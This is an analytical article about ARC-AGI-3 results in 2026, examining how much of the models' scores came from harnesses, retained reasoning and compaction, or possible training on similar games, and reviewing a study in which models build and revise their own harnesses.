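ARC Prize sees the 2026 results as part of a wider change. According to Faisal, it believes leading AI systems can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally. The organizers mention OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of a fluid under an outside force, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. They believe this work draws on the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3, namely finding goals, planning, remembering and exploring.

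That gives some support to the idea that ARC scores reflect broader ability, since training on generated grid puzzles could not have prepared a model for those proofs. But this evidence applies mainly to the large commercial models. Chen's system may be equally versatile, but neither a score on grid puzzles nor a different model's proof can establish that.

The 2026 contest was the last to use ARC-AGI-2, as the organizers had announced before it began. They plan to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. It will test what they call the "invention gap", with tasks that require a solver to create new ideas as well as apply known ones.

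Such tasks should be harder to prepare for. A developer can generate a million puzzles from known ideas such as falling, cropping and filling holes, but it is much less clear how to generate practice for an idea nobody has had yet. However, if the organizers keep their rule that untrained people must be able to solve the tasks, the ideas will have to be simple enough for ordinary people to think of during a test. A large language model may well be able to produce many of them beforehand as training material. The organizers would also need to know whether an idea is new to the system they are testing, which for most models would require access to training data that the developers haven't disclosed.

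## ARC-AGI-3 in 2026: how much of the score comes from the software around the model

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games in ARC Prize's official setup, 38.3% after OpenAI turned on two settings, and 95.35% inside a harness called Schema. Nobody had retrained the model in between. The gains came from software that people had written around it, so critics could again ask how much of the score was due to those people.

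In September, a newer OpenAI model scored 99.9% on hidden games without any software made for ARC. This largely answers the objection that high scores come from harnesses, but the model may have been trained on similar games.

### Games that are hard to prepare for

The makers of ARC-AGI-3 wanted each game to differ from existing video games and from the other games in the set. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a practical test for whether two games in the set are too similar. The makers compared one program that solved both games with two separate programs that each solved one. If the single program was at least 50% shorter than the two separate programs combined, they considered the games too similar.

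The test excludes near-copies, but games that share most of their logic can still pass. Suppose the shortest solutions to two games are 200 lines each. The games fail only if a program of 200 lines or fewer solves both, in which case the second game takes no extra code. If the two solutions had 150 lines in common, a joint program would need 250 lines and the games would pass.

The makers also gave each game a four-character code, such as ls20, because a descriptive name might hint at the goal. They ran software that pressed keys at random for up to a million steps to check that luck alone would not beat any level after the tutorial. This was a concern because the winner of a preview contest in 2025 had scored 12.58% largely by trying many actions, using a small neural network to predict which ones would change the picture.

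The strongest protection is the number of hidden games. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one, whereas 110 of the 135 ARC-AGI-3 games are hidden. According to the April 2026 report, the hidden games are much harder than the public ones and share few mechanics with them.

In its testing policy, as it stood in November, ARC Prize instead calls the public games harder than the hidden, semi-private ones and expects systems to score higher on the semi-private set. The policy gives no reason for the change. GPT-5.6 Sol's official scores, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, fit the April description better. Most harness builders have published scores only for the public games, and this contradiction makes it hard to guess how their systems would do on hidden games.

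### The rules on harnesses

ARC Prize wanted its official leaderboard to show how models deal with games that nobody prepared them for. The April report names two kinds of overfitting that would spoil this:

- Task-specific overfitting, when someone who knows the public games trains or configures a system and then tests it on the same games.
- Domain-specific overfitting, when someone builds a system for ARC-AGI-3 in general, either with a harness that contains strategies for such games or by training on many generated imitations.

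The official leaderboard therefore used only hidden games. Every model got the same short prompt and no tools, such as a code interpreter. Builders of special harnesses could report their own scores on a separate community leaderboard, but ARC Prize does not normally verify those scores.

To justify these rules, ARC Prize cites an experiment in which outside researchers built harnesses around three public games. ARC Prize then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not yet seen. One harness, from Duke University, let the model run Python code to search the record of its earlier moves, so the model did not have to keep every grid in its context. On a variant of the game TR87, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

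ARC Prize concludes that harnesses tuned on known games do not carry over to unknown ones, but the example only partly supports this. TR87 was not one of the three games the researchers had worked on (ls20, ft09 and vc33), so the Duke harness apparently helped enormously on one unfamiliar game and not at all on another. The harness was therefore unreliable, but this is also evidence that a harness can contain something more general than tricks for particular games. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox, who led the Duke work, and co-authors later won first place in ARC Prize's 2026 paper awards for a system that, like the Duke harness, lets the model search a complete history with code.

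The official setup was also software with design choices, and ARC Prize kept adjusting it. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, which announced a record of 1.5%, also mentions a new version of the prompt with a more explicit invitation for models to write down information for their next turn.

### Two settings that tripled a score

In the spring, ARC Prize went through two models' logs from every public game to find where their reasoning failed. OpenAI then examined GPT-5.6 Sol's games in the same way and reached a different conclusion. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes much of GPT-5.6 Sol's confusion to how the official software handled the model's memory.

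GPT-5.6 Sol produces hidden reasoning before it answers, and the official software discarded that reasoning after every move. On the next turn, the model still had its recent moves and the brief notes attached to them, but not the plans or guesses behind them, so it had to work out the game again.

The software also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A 64 by 64 grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the conversation could hold about 42 grids. A player that needed 50 moves to understand the first levels would no longer see its earliest moves by the time it had to combine what it had learned.

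OpenAI kept the model's private reasoning from turn to turn and replaced the deletion of old messages with "compaction", which summarizes a long conversation so that the model can continue from the summary. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. In one game where no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels.

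The 25-point gain required no knowledge of the games. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and in its coding agent Codex, and it trained the model to work with them. It published only the combined gain, so the contribution of each setting is unknown. A score of 100% represents an efficient player who finishes every level, and OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester would score 48%. By that estimate, the model went from about a quarter of the average tester's score to about four fifths.

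Chollet largely accepted the point. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings available to every customer. He saw a "potential parity issue" if companies use different settings, but thought the differences acceptable as long as ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost. Claude Opus 5 had just set the official record at 30.2%, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and some of that lead may have come from Sol's use of an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had.

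### Schema and the use of a simulated game

Schema raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by another 57 points. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, compare Schema's method to physics. The model decides which parts of the grid are objects, writes the game's rules as a program, checks the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan.

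In a made-up game, b is a blue block, g is grey and t is a target. The player presses key 1 twice:

```
start        key 1        key 1 again
. b . g t    . . b g t    . . b g t
. . . . .    . . . . .    . . . . .
```

After the first press, the model might write the rule "key 1 moves the blue block one cell to the right". This rule predicts that the second press will put the block on the grey cell. The block stays where it is, so the program is wrong, and the model adds "unless that cell is grey" to the rule. Once it has also learned what the other keys do, it can use the program to search for a way round the obstacle: down, right, right, up. The search may try thousands of sequences, but ARC Prize counts only the four real moves.

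An ordinary model can reason this way without being told to, but it may not do so consistently. Schema makes the model write the rules in a form that a computer can check, so an error in them shows up as a wrong prediction. The designers chose this procedure because it suits games with fixed, hidden rules, and they did not have to know the details of any particular game, such as that it contains grey walls.

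Some of the 57 points must come from more ordinary advantages. GPT-5.6 Sol could run code inside Schema, which the official setup did not allow. Schema also replayed any game that scored below 80, using a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result. The official tests use a single run. A system equally likely to score 60 or 90 each time it plays a game would average 75 on a single run, but 82.5 under Schema's rule. Zeng and colleagues measured both their results themselves, on games anyone could study.

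With the other pair of models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, Schema scored about 99%. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) cites Zeng and colleagues' result of 42.83% for the same two models in Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, without a special harness. Claude Code can also write and run programs, so that ability does not explain Schema's advantage. The designers' procedure apparently contributed a lot, at least with the models of mid-2026.

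### How much has to be made for the games?

Other builders tested how much of this software they could leave out. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that also maintains a program that models each game and tries to simplify it. The agent has fixed interfaces, checking programs and a controller that runs its plans, but no code or prompts written for individual games. With GPT-5.5, which had scored 0.4% in the official setup, the agent scored 58.12% on the public set and completed 15 of the 25 games.

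Any coding agent with broad access to a computer may find information about a game without playing it. The same paper describes earlier versions of its harness that had such leaks and explains how the later version closed the known ones. Outsiders have to check what the designers wrote into these agents, as they would with an ordinary puzzle solver, and also what the agents could look up.

Maintaining a program doesn't always help the agent. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models* (2026) points out that writing and updating one takes time and memory, and that plans based on a wrong program can mislead the agent. A capable model might do better if it decided when to write one.

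DreamTeam, an earlier system from NVIDIA researchers, had six specialized agents with 1,821 lines of instructions, plus 4,690 lines of code that checked proposed rules against past observations. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports replacing all this with one agent in a general framework and a 50-line file of instructions for ARC-AGI-3. With the new version, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on the public games. The agent still saved programs that encoded the rules in 22 of the 25 games, but it wrote them itself, about 4,400 lines in total.

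So more than 6,000 lines of specialized text and code were unnecessary, at least for that score. The remaining 50 lines may still matter, because a short instruction to write down the rules and test them can pass on the most valuable thing the designers had learned. The framework also supplied memory and a place to run code, so the 72-point gain over the official setup came from both general tools and a small amount of advice about ARC.

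In August, another NVIDIA system, AVO, used Claude Opus 5 to complete all 183 levels of the public games and scored 100%. NVIDIA originally developed AVO to speed up the small programs that run on graphics processors. In one seven-day run, it explored more than 500 ideas for improving such a program and kept 40 versions. AVO keeps a memory across conversations and has a supervisor that steps in when the main agent stops making progress.

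NVIDIA kept this agent and gave it a new connection to the games, which sent each grid as text and listed the available actions without explaining them. NVIDIA did not require a program of the rules, because it considered this too specific to ARC. AVO's main parts were therefore general, but its connection to the games borrowed several ideas from VISTA, a harness that other researchers had designed for ARC-AGI-3.

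VISTA also completed all 183 levels with Opus 5, using ordinary Claude Code as the agent. It took 7,542 actions, compared with AVO's 6,624. AVO's memory and supervisor may have saved some actions, but VISTA finished the games without them. This suggests that both results came mainly from Opus 5 and a suitable connection to the games.

NVIDIA warns against reading the rise from 30% to 100% as AVO's contribution. The official test of Opus 5 used a different reasoning setting, a very different setup, and the semi-private games, while AVO played the public ones. The public games had been available for months, so designers could test their choices on them, and text about them may have reached the model's training data. Under ARC Prize's April definition, even a general agent counts as overfitted if someone who knows the public games configures it and then tests it on them. That may judge AVO's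 design too strictly, but it is a good reason not to treat the 100% as a measure of how AVO would do on new games.

Software companies had similar success with ordinary products. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a general agent kit that also ran Claude Opus 5. The model writes its next moves to a file, a small program carries them out, and the results go into a log that the model can search. The Duke harness is based on the same idea. The vendor cites research in which specialized harnesses, including Schema, used 4.2 to 5.8 times as many tokens as this method for similar scores.

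The table lists results on the public games, from the least specialized software to the most.

| Setup | Model | Score | Made or adjusted for ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official setup, July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | A short prompt and a connection to the games |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.3% | Nothing more |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | 42.8% | No special harness |
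| AVO | Claude Opus 5 | 100% | A connection partly based on VISTA |
| NVIDIA's framework | GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.1% | 50 lines of instructions |
| Schema | GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.35% | A procedure for finding and testing the rules |

The scores do not rise steadily with the amount of specialized software, because the models differ. GPT-5.6 Sol needed advice or a fixed procedure to get above 80%, whereas Opus 5 did so without either. Designers can therefore help a weaker model a lot on the same games where they can help a stronger model very little.

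### GPT-6 Astra on the hidden games

On September 3, ARC Prize published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the 55 semi-private games, using two setups. The Standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compacts long conversations, much like the settings OpenAI had tried in July. The scores and costs come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

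| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

More reasoning made the Standard runs cheaper, because the model finished games in fewer moves and ARC Prize paid for fewer requests. It also raised the score by 24 points between medium and maximum effort. With the Provider Adapter, the effort setting made almost no difference. Longer reasoning helps more when the model has to reconstruct its conclusions on every turn than when it keeps them from earlier turns.

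TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none". If that setting works as its name suggests, there was little or no hidden reasoning to preserve. The adapter's advantage in that run would then have come mostly from how it kept the visible conversation, and perhaps from reasoning the model wrote out in its ordinary replies.

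News reports often compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW, which had made this comparison itself, points out that the two figures come from different harnesses. In the standard setup, switching from Sol to Astra raised the score from 7.8% to 62.7%, or 55 points. With retained reasoning and compaction, the switch raised it from 38.3% to between 98% and 100%, or about 60 points, although Sol's 38.3% is for public games. These memory settings added 25 points to Sol's score and 36 to Astra's at maximum effort. By these figures, changing the model raised scores more than changing the software did.

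By the end of the year, other companies' models showed similar gaps. Faisal gives the Standard scores released in December and the adapter scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's results page, which lists one score per release without naming the harness. It is presumably the adapter score, because it is well above the Standard one.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
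|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

With the adapters, the three models score within three points of each other. In the Standard harness, they are more than 30 points apart, and Fable 5.2 is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. A different model scores highest in each column.

### Was the standard setup unfair?

OpenAI argues that the official software made its models perform worse than they do in normal use. The models had learned to solve long tasks with their earlier reasoning available, but did not have it during the test. The people who supplied the human baseline could remember their earlier thinking. They would also have done worse if an examiner had erased their thoughts after every move and left them only a notepad, and few would have blamed their intelligence. The adapter runs were also cheaper, and used 49%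 fewer tokens on the games that Astra solved in both setups.

The opposing argument starts from ARC Prize's original position that a generally intelligent system should not need outside help with each new task. The Standard harness gives a model a notepad where it can record anything it considers important, and deciding what to record is part of coping with an unfamiliar situation. Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with this harness, so the notepad can't be the only obstacle for models that scored 50% or 70%. TNW similarly argues that an assembled system got the 99.9%, while OpenAI sells a model.

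The last objection seems weak to me, because TNW also reports that the adapter uses documented features that any developer can switch on. The argument about note-taking is better, but note-taking is a general skill, and a system that does it poorly has a real weakness even if it is good at discovering rules. A model's Standard score depends more on how well it chooses what to write down, while its adapter score depends more on what it can do when its memory works as its makers intended.

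It is easier to judge whose knowledge produced the score with the adapter than with Schema. The adapter preserves reasoning and summarizes the conversation, which gives the model no information about grids, keys or hidden goals. In Chollet's terms, a working memory is much more clearly a way of learning than knowledge of the task, which fits his decision to accept OpenAI's settings.

The adapters have disadvantages. Each company designs its own, so a comparison between companies also compares their software. ARC Prize also cannot read the preserved reasoning, which it calls "opaque" and passes back to the company's system. It now publishes both kinds of result under separate labels, which seems the right solution.

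### A high score without a special harness

GPT-6 Astra had no procedure like Schema's to follow, and ARC Prize's policy is to leave code execution and other tools off unless it says otherwise. Astra still used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels in unpublished games. ARC Prize also observed it turning games into compact symbolic models and inventing a shorthand for them, so it did on its own something close to what Schema had required of earlier models.

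Most of the usual ways that designers' knowledge of ARC can raise a score contributed little or nothing to Astra's adapter score. There was no hand-written language of moves, the prompt was generic, and nothing suggests that OpenAI designed the network around ARC. Reporting the best of several effort settings added only about three points. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3". The harness is no longer a good reason to dispute that, and the main uncertainty is the training data.

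*ARC-AGI-3* had predicted that the best ideas from independent harnesses would end up inside the models. Its precedent is step-by-step reasoning, which outsiders first added to GPT-3 through prompting and OpenAI later built into o1. Schema's method may have been built into Astra in a similar way in the two months before its release, but Astra could equally have learned to represent rules symbolically from its general training in programming. If a company did train a model on records of successful harness runs, the designers' ideas would still contribute to the score, but they would be in weights that nobody outside the company can examine instead of in published software.

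### Training on similar games

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have not publicly established how much their models practised on games like these. Such practice would be feasible, because ARC Prize has published software that can run ARC-AGI-3 games at more than 1,000 frames a second. A coding model could write new games for it and a second model could play them, with the software automatically reporting which levels the second model completed. A company could then train the model on its successful runs, as with generated ARC puzzles.

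Training on generated games could help a model even if none of them closely resembled a hidden game. Suppose a company trained a model on a million games in which key presses move objects, walls block them, switches change other objects, and a level ends when something reaches a target. A hidden game might combine these mechanics in a new way. The model would still have to find the combination, but it would already know which experiments usually reveal how a game works. ARC Prize counts this as domain-specific overfitting, even if the model had never seen the hidden game.

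ARC Prize partly protects its tests from companies that aim only at them by requiring providers of commercial models on the verified leaderboard to earn more than $10 million a month. The theory is that customers would push a company towards models that work in general. The rule should exclude a small firm whose model can only play ARC games, but it does much less to stop a large company from training one model for both its customers and ARC-AGI-3.

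The organizers also watch the gap between public and semi-private scores. They require companies to delete the semi-private games after a test, but they admit that some could leak over time. A shrinking gap may mean that the semi-private games have become familiar. The gap is less informative when scores are near 100%, because it has to be small. It also can't reveal practice on generated games, a limitation that applied to the static puzzles too.

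Results on other tests give mixed evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten *Pokémon FireRed* and a random daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's training data ended. It could evidently handle long games outside ARC, which was one reason OpenAI suspected the official setup. But these games are full of words and familiar conventions, which ARC-AGI-3 leaves out.

GPT-6 Astra's progress was also less even than its ARC score suggests. TNW reports that it scored 61 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, the same as the model it replaced. On ARC-AGI-3, it scored 55 points higher than that model in the same Standard setup. Heavy training by OpenAI on similar games could explain the difference, but so could an improvement in exploring and remembering that the index hardly measures. The second explanation would also fit Astra's improvement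 on long office tasks.

A model can do well on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and still do very badly on the games of ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's results page lists several such models, including Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, which scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, and the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored 78.1% and 5.81%. The leading companies must have added something that these models lack, either in training or in how their models manage long tasks. Outsiders can't tell whether it was practice on similar games unless the companies describe their training data or train a copy of a model without such practice.

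## When the model builds its own harness: a controlled study

People designed the harnesses that brought GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 close to 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. They looked at where a model went wrong and changed the software around it. If models could do this work themselves, there would be less reason to credit a high score to people. Lehmann and Vahdati tested whether they could by having models write their own harnesses, play five games with them, and then rewrite them twice.

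On average, rewriting the harness raised scores three times as much on the five games the models had studied as on twenty other games. But some models built strong harnesses on the first attempt. The best of these scored within three points of perfect on the twenty other games, before the model that built it had received any scores.

### How the models built their harnesses

The study covered seven models. All of them worked at high reasoning effort, and Sol and Opus 5 also worked at extra-high effort, which makes nine conditions. Lehmann and Vahdati ran each condition three times from scratch, for a total of 27 independent lineages. A lineage consists of a first harness and its two revisions, and it went through these steps:

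1. The model worked in OpenCode, a general coding agent similar to Claude Code. It received a short instruction to build a system for ARC-AGI-3 games, the rules of the interface, a price list, and a program through which the harness could call the model. It received no sample solver and no advice on memory or planning.
2. The researchers' software checked that the harness could run and make moves in two of the five development games. If it couldn't, the model read the error logs and had up to ten chances to repair it.
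3. The harness played all five development games. The model then received its code, scores, costs and a record of its moves, and could change anything or leave the harness alone.
4. The revised harness played the five games again, and the model had a second chance to revise it.

Every version also played the twenty held-out games, whose results were never given to the models. No person edited the code or gave advice between the steps.

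The table gives the average held-out score for the three lineages in each condition.

| Model and reasoning effort | First harness | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 82.9 | 94.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 42.0 | 41.9 |
| Claude Opus 5, extra high | 31.3 | 39.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 26.2 | 28.6 |
| Claude Fable 5, high | 21.1 | 23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 11.7 | 15.4 |
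| GPT-5.6 Terra, high | 4.2 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Individual first harnesses scored from 0 to 97.14, and their designs also varied widely. Some showed the model the screen and asked for several moves at a time. Others kept manuals, simulated the game, or left most decisions to fixed code. Opus 5's final harnesses called the model only 14 to 18 times per game, so the model had decided much of the strategy before the game began.

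### The harness adaptation gap

Lehmann and Vahdati define the harness adaptation gap as the gain on the development games minus the gain on the held-out games:

G = (D₂ − D₀) − (T₂ − T₀)

D₀ and D₂ are the average scores on the development games before and after the two revisions, and T₀ and T₂ are the same averages for the held-out games. A revision that makes the harness explore more carefully should help about equally on both sets and leave G near zero. A revision that adds code for a mechanic found in only one development game raises D and leaves T unchanged.

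Across the 27 lineages, the development average rose from 26.13 to 34.55 and the held-out average from 24.54 to 27.34. The gap was therefore

G = 8.42 − 2.80 = 5.62 points

The average held-out gain was 2.80 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.44 to 7.35. To calculate the interval, Lehmann and Vahdati repeatedly drew 27 lineages at random from the study, allowing repeats, and recorded how much the average changed from draw to draw. The interval includes zero because results varied so much between lineages, with 15 improving on the held-out games and 12 getting worse. Their changes had a standard deviation of 11.92 points, which gives the average a standard error of 11.92 / √27, or 2.3 points. The average gain is therefore only 1.2 standard errors above zero.

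The revisions may still have helped on average, since a true gain of five points would also fit the data. The study was too small to tell, because detecting a gain of three points reliably would take about 126 lineages. Astra accounts for much of the average gain, which falls to 1.72 points without its three lineages.

The interval for the gap runs from 1.78 to 9.77, which excludes zero. But this calculation treats the choice of games as fixed, and the games differed a great deal. The average change on a single held-out game ranged from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 20. Given that variation, a rough calculation suggests that five randomly chosen games would differ from the other twenty by at least 5.6 points about one time in seven, even if no model had fitted its harness to them. One development game, on which the average rose by almost 19 points, contributes nearly half of the gap. The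 figures suggest fitting, but experiments on other tasks strengthen the case.

### Machines also fit harnesses to the tasks they study

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined an automatic method that repeatedly tries a harness on a set of tasks and revises it. They used Terminal-Bench, a test of practical command-line work. With access to the tests that decide whether a task is solved, the revised harnesses solved 69.7% of tasks on a single attempt, compared with 67.6% for the original. Running the original harness five times and keeping any attempt that passed the tests solved 82.0%. The revised harnesses also transferred poorly to tasks outside the set used for revision.

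According to *RRSI* (2026), this can happen when the search writes benchmark-specific patterns into a harness or keeps a version that scored well by chance. People make the same mistakes when they adjust a solver to a leaderboard, so replacing the human engineer with a model doesn't remove the problem.

Some fitting is legitimate, however. On ARC-AGI-3, Wang, Zhu and colleagues let a model revise its harness while it worked on a single game. This improved scores by 80% over repeated attempts with a fixed harness and the same budget. The system adapted to the game it was being tested on, as networks do in test-time training, and ARC is supposed to measure that kind of learning.

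Two of Sol's lineages show how different the effects of a revision can be. In one, the first revised harness allowed only 100 decisions per game and ran out in three development games. The model raised the limit to 120, gave itself better descriptions of objects and animations, and added a memory of completed levels. The held-out score rose from 29.24 to 53.56. None of these changes depended on the rules of a particular game, which may be why they transferred.

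In the other lineage, Sol replaced a continuing conversation with separate calls that carried only a short notebook. Over the two revisions, the cost per game fell from $31.39 to $7.18, and the held-out score fell from 43.95 to 21.99. The development score fell too, so this was a bad change rather than overfitting. Sol had removed much the same context that OpenAI restored by keeping its reasoning from turn to turn, but Lehmann and Vahdati did not test whether losing that context caused the drop.

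### No model kept an earlier version

The models could have left a harness unchanged, but they never did. Each of the 54 revisions added or removed at least 84 lines of code, and half changed 449 or more.

Lehmann and Vahdati calculated what would have happened if each lineage had used whichever of its three versions scored highest on the development games. This rule would have kept the first harness in nine lineages and the first revision in six. The average held-out gain would have been 4.53 points instead of 2.80, with an interval from 0.81 to 8.68, and five lineages would have lost points instead of twelve. Choosing the version with the highest held-out score in each lineage would have raised the average gain to 6.13 points.

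They thought of the rule after seeing the held-out scores, so it still needs a test on new lineages. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the models, because the rule uses scores from the five games, whereas a model had to submit its revision before anyone had scored it on them. A human engineer who couldn't test a new version properly might also have replaced a good version with a worse one, though a cautious engineer with so little evidence would sometimes have left the code alone.

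Methods with a stricter procedure have done better on other tasks. *Self-Harness* (2026) has a model propose limited edits and accepts them only after an evaluation. It reports improvements in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, with no loss on held-out tasks. *HarnessCompass* (2026) also requires edits to be useful beyond particular tasks. On 450 programming tasks not used in the revisions, it scored 60.4%, compared with 54.7% for an earlier method. *RRSI* restricts edits and accounts for noise and cost when accepting them. Over 20 to 40 rounds, it gained up to 4.3 points on benchmarks not used for development. Two unrestricted revisions are therefore too few to show how far models can get with this kind of engineering.

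### Swapping the builder and the player

In the main experiment, the same model built the harness and played using it, so a low score could result from a weak harness or weak play. Lehmann and Vahdati separated these causes by giving some finished harnesses to other models.

Terra and Luna scored only 1 to 6 points more with Sol's harnesses than with their own, and 19 to 26 points less than Sol did with the same harnesses. They evidently couldn't play well enough to benefit much. Sol scored near the bottom of the scale with Sonnet 5's harnesses, about 25 points below its score with its own. Sonnet 5's harnesses ran without errors but prevented a capable player from playing well.

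So the harness doesn't account for a fixed share of a score. A good harness added little to a weak model's score, and Sol showed little of its ability when it played with a bad one. Each combination of model and harness played the twenty games only once, and nobody tested Sonnet with one of Sol's harnesses, so we don't know how well Sonnet could play.

*Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) reports a perfect score for Opus 5 at extra-high effort, using a harness designed by people. At the same setting, the harnesses that Opus 5 built for itself averaged 39.9. Both projects used the same five games for development, but Tycho's designers also compared four versions on all 25 games before choosing one, and Tycho called the model about 600 times per game. Some of the 60-point difference may therefore come from extra computing and a less strict separation between development and test games,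 rather than human design skill.

### What the models may have known about ARC-AGI-3

Astra's first harnesses averaged 82.9 although no person had told the model how any game worked. This is good evidence that a harness can succeed without human knowledge of particular games. The model might still have picked up some such knowledge in training.

The build instruction named ARC-AGI-3, and the start command gave the harness each game's ID, such as ls20. A model trained on text about the benchmark could therefore connect that text to the task. If its first attempt needed repair, the model could also have learned a little about two development games from the logs of the initial check.

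OpenAI lists 30 April 2026 as Astra's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives May 2026 for Opus 5. ARC-AGI-3 came out in March, before both cutoffs. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) described an agent for the preview games and printed pictures of six of them. Three of those six, ls20, sp80 and lp85, were among the twenty held-out games.

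Anthropic has also trained on public ARC material before. In a correction to its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, it said it had trained the model on tasks from both public sets of ARC-AGI-1, after first mentioning only the training set. No similar disclosure settles whether it trained Opus 5 on games like those in ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder notes that Anthropic could have done so because the format was public by then, but gives no evidence that it did. On a private set of puzzle games called Witness, Opus 5 roughly tied with Fable 5, although it was far ahead on ARC-AGI-3.

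Memory of the public games is probably not the whole explanation. Opus 5 has a slightly later cutoff than Astra, yet its first harnesses averaged only 11.7 and 31.3. Astra also scored 99.9% on hidden games using software that contained no information about them, so it did not need to remember a game to play it well.

That last result also makes Astra's success as an engineer less impressive, because a model that plays so well may need little more than a harness that doesn't interfere with its play. Sol is a more useful case. The harnesses it built at extra-high effort averaged about 42, close to the 38.3% it had scored on all 25 public games with OpenAI's two general settings. Sol could write a working harness by itself, but its design was not clearly better than the settings OpenAI offers every customer.

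Hiding the benchmark's name can make recall harder. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, removed every reference to ARC and the true game codes from what the agent could see. Sol still completed every level of the public games. Rodionov warns that a model could recognize a game from the picture alone. The experiment also doesn't directly test self-built harnesses, because people designed this agent's instructions.

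A better test would repeat Lehmann and Vahdati's study on unpublished games. The twenty held-out games were already public, although the models got no feedback on them. A harness revised for five public games might transfer even less well to the hidden games, which share few mechanics with the public ones.

Outsiders can't use the hidden games, but they can make new ones. For *Continual-ARC* (2026), agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 28 games with ARC Prize's software and designed them to differ from the 25 public ones. Opus 5.5 solved all 112 levels it played. This is less surprising because the same model wrote the games, and several are versions of well-known puzzles. No person has played them, so there is no human baseline. New games could still show whether a self-built harness works on something its model has never read about.

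### Notations a solver makes for itself

A harness exists before the game starts, whereas Astra created the shorthand that ARC Prize noticed during play. It used the shorthand to write down a game's rules, keep track of the current position and plan its moves. In the made-up game with a blue block and a grey obstacle, such notes might look like this:

```
note                       meaning
b(r,c)                     the blue block is in row r, column c
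1: c+1 unless g(r,c+1)     key 1 moves it right unless grey is there
win: b = t                 the level ends when it reaches the target
```

ARC Prize compares the shorthand to a domain-specific language, but it differs from the languages that people wrote for the earlier puzzles. Wind chose his operations before his program saw a hidden task, and the program could not add to them. Astra writes its notation after seeing how the game behaves, and it can invent a symbol for anything it discovers. In Chollet's terms, Wind's operations were prior knowledge, while the rules in Astra's notes come from experience during the task.

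Astra learned about coordinates, conditions and variables from mathematics and programs that people had written. But this knowledge would be just as useful for describing a chess position or a train timetable, while an operation that deletes repeated rows of coloured cells would not. Wind's language had the advantage that a computer carried out its operations exactly. Astra's shorthand consists of notes, so a mistake can go unnoticed until a move fails.

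Other systems have the model write its notation as executable code. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) gives Opus 5 an empty "concept book" at the start of each game. Over the 25 public games, the model recorded 742 concepts, or about 30 per game, and later withdrew 143 of them. People designed the book and the procedure for revising it, but the model supplied the entries. DreamCoder, by contrast, started from operations that people had written for ARC.

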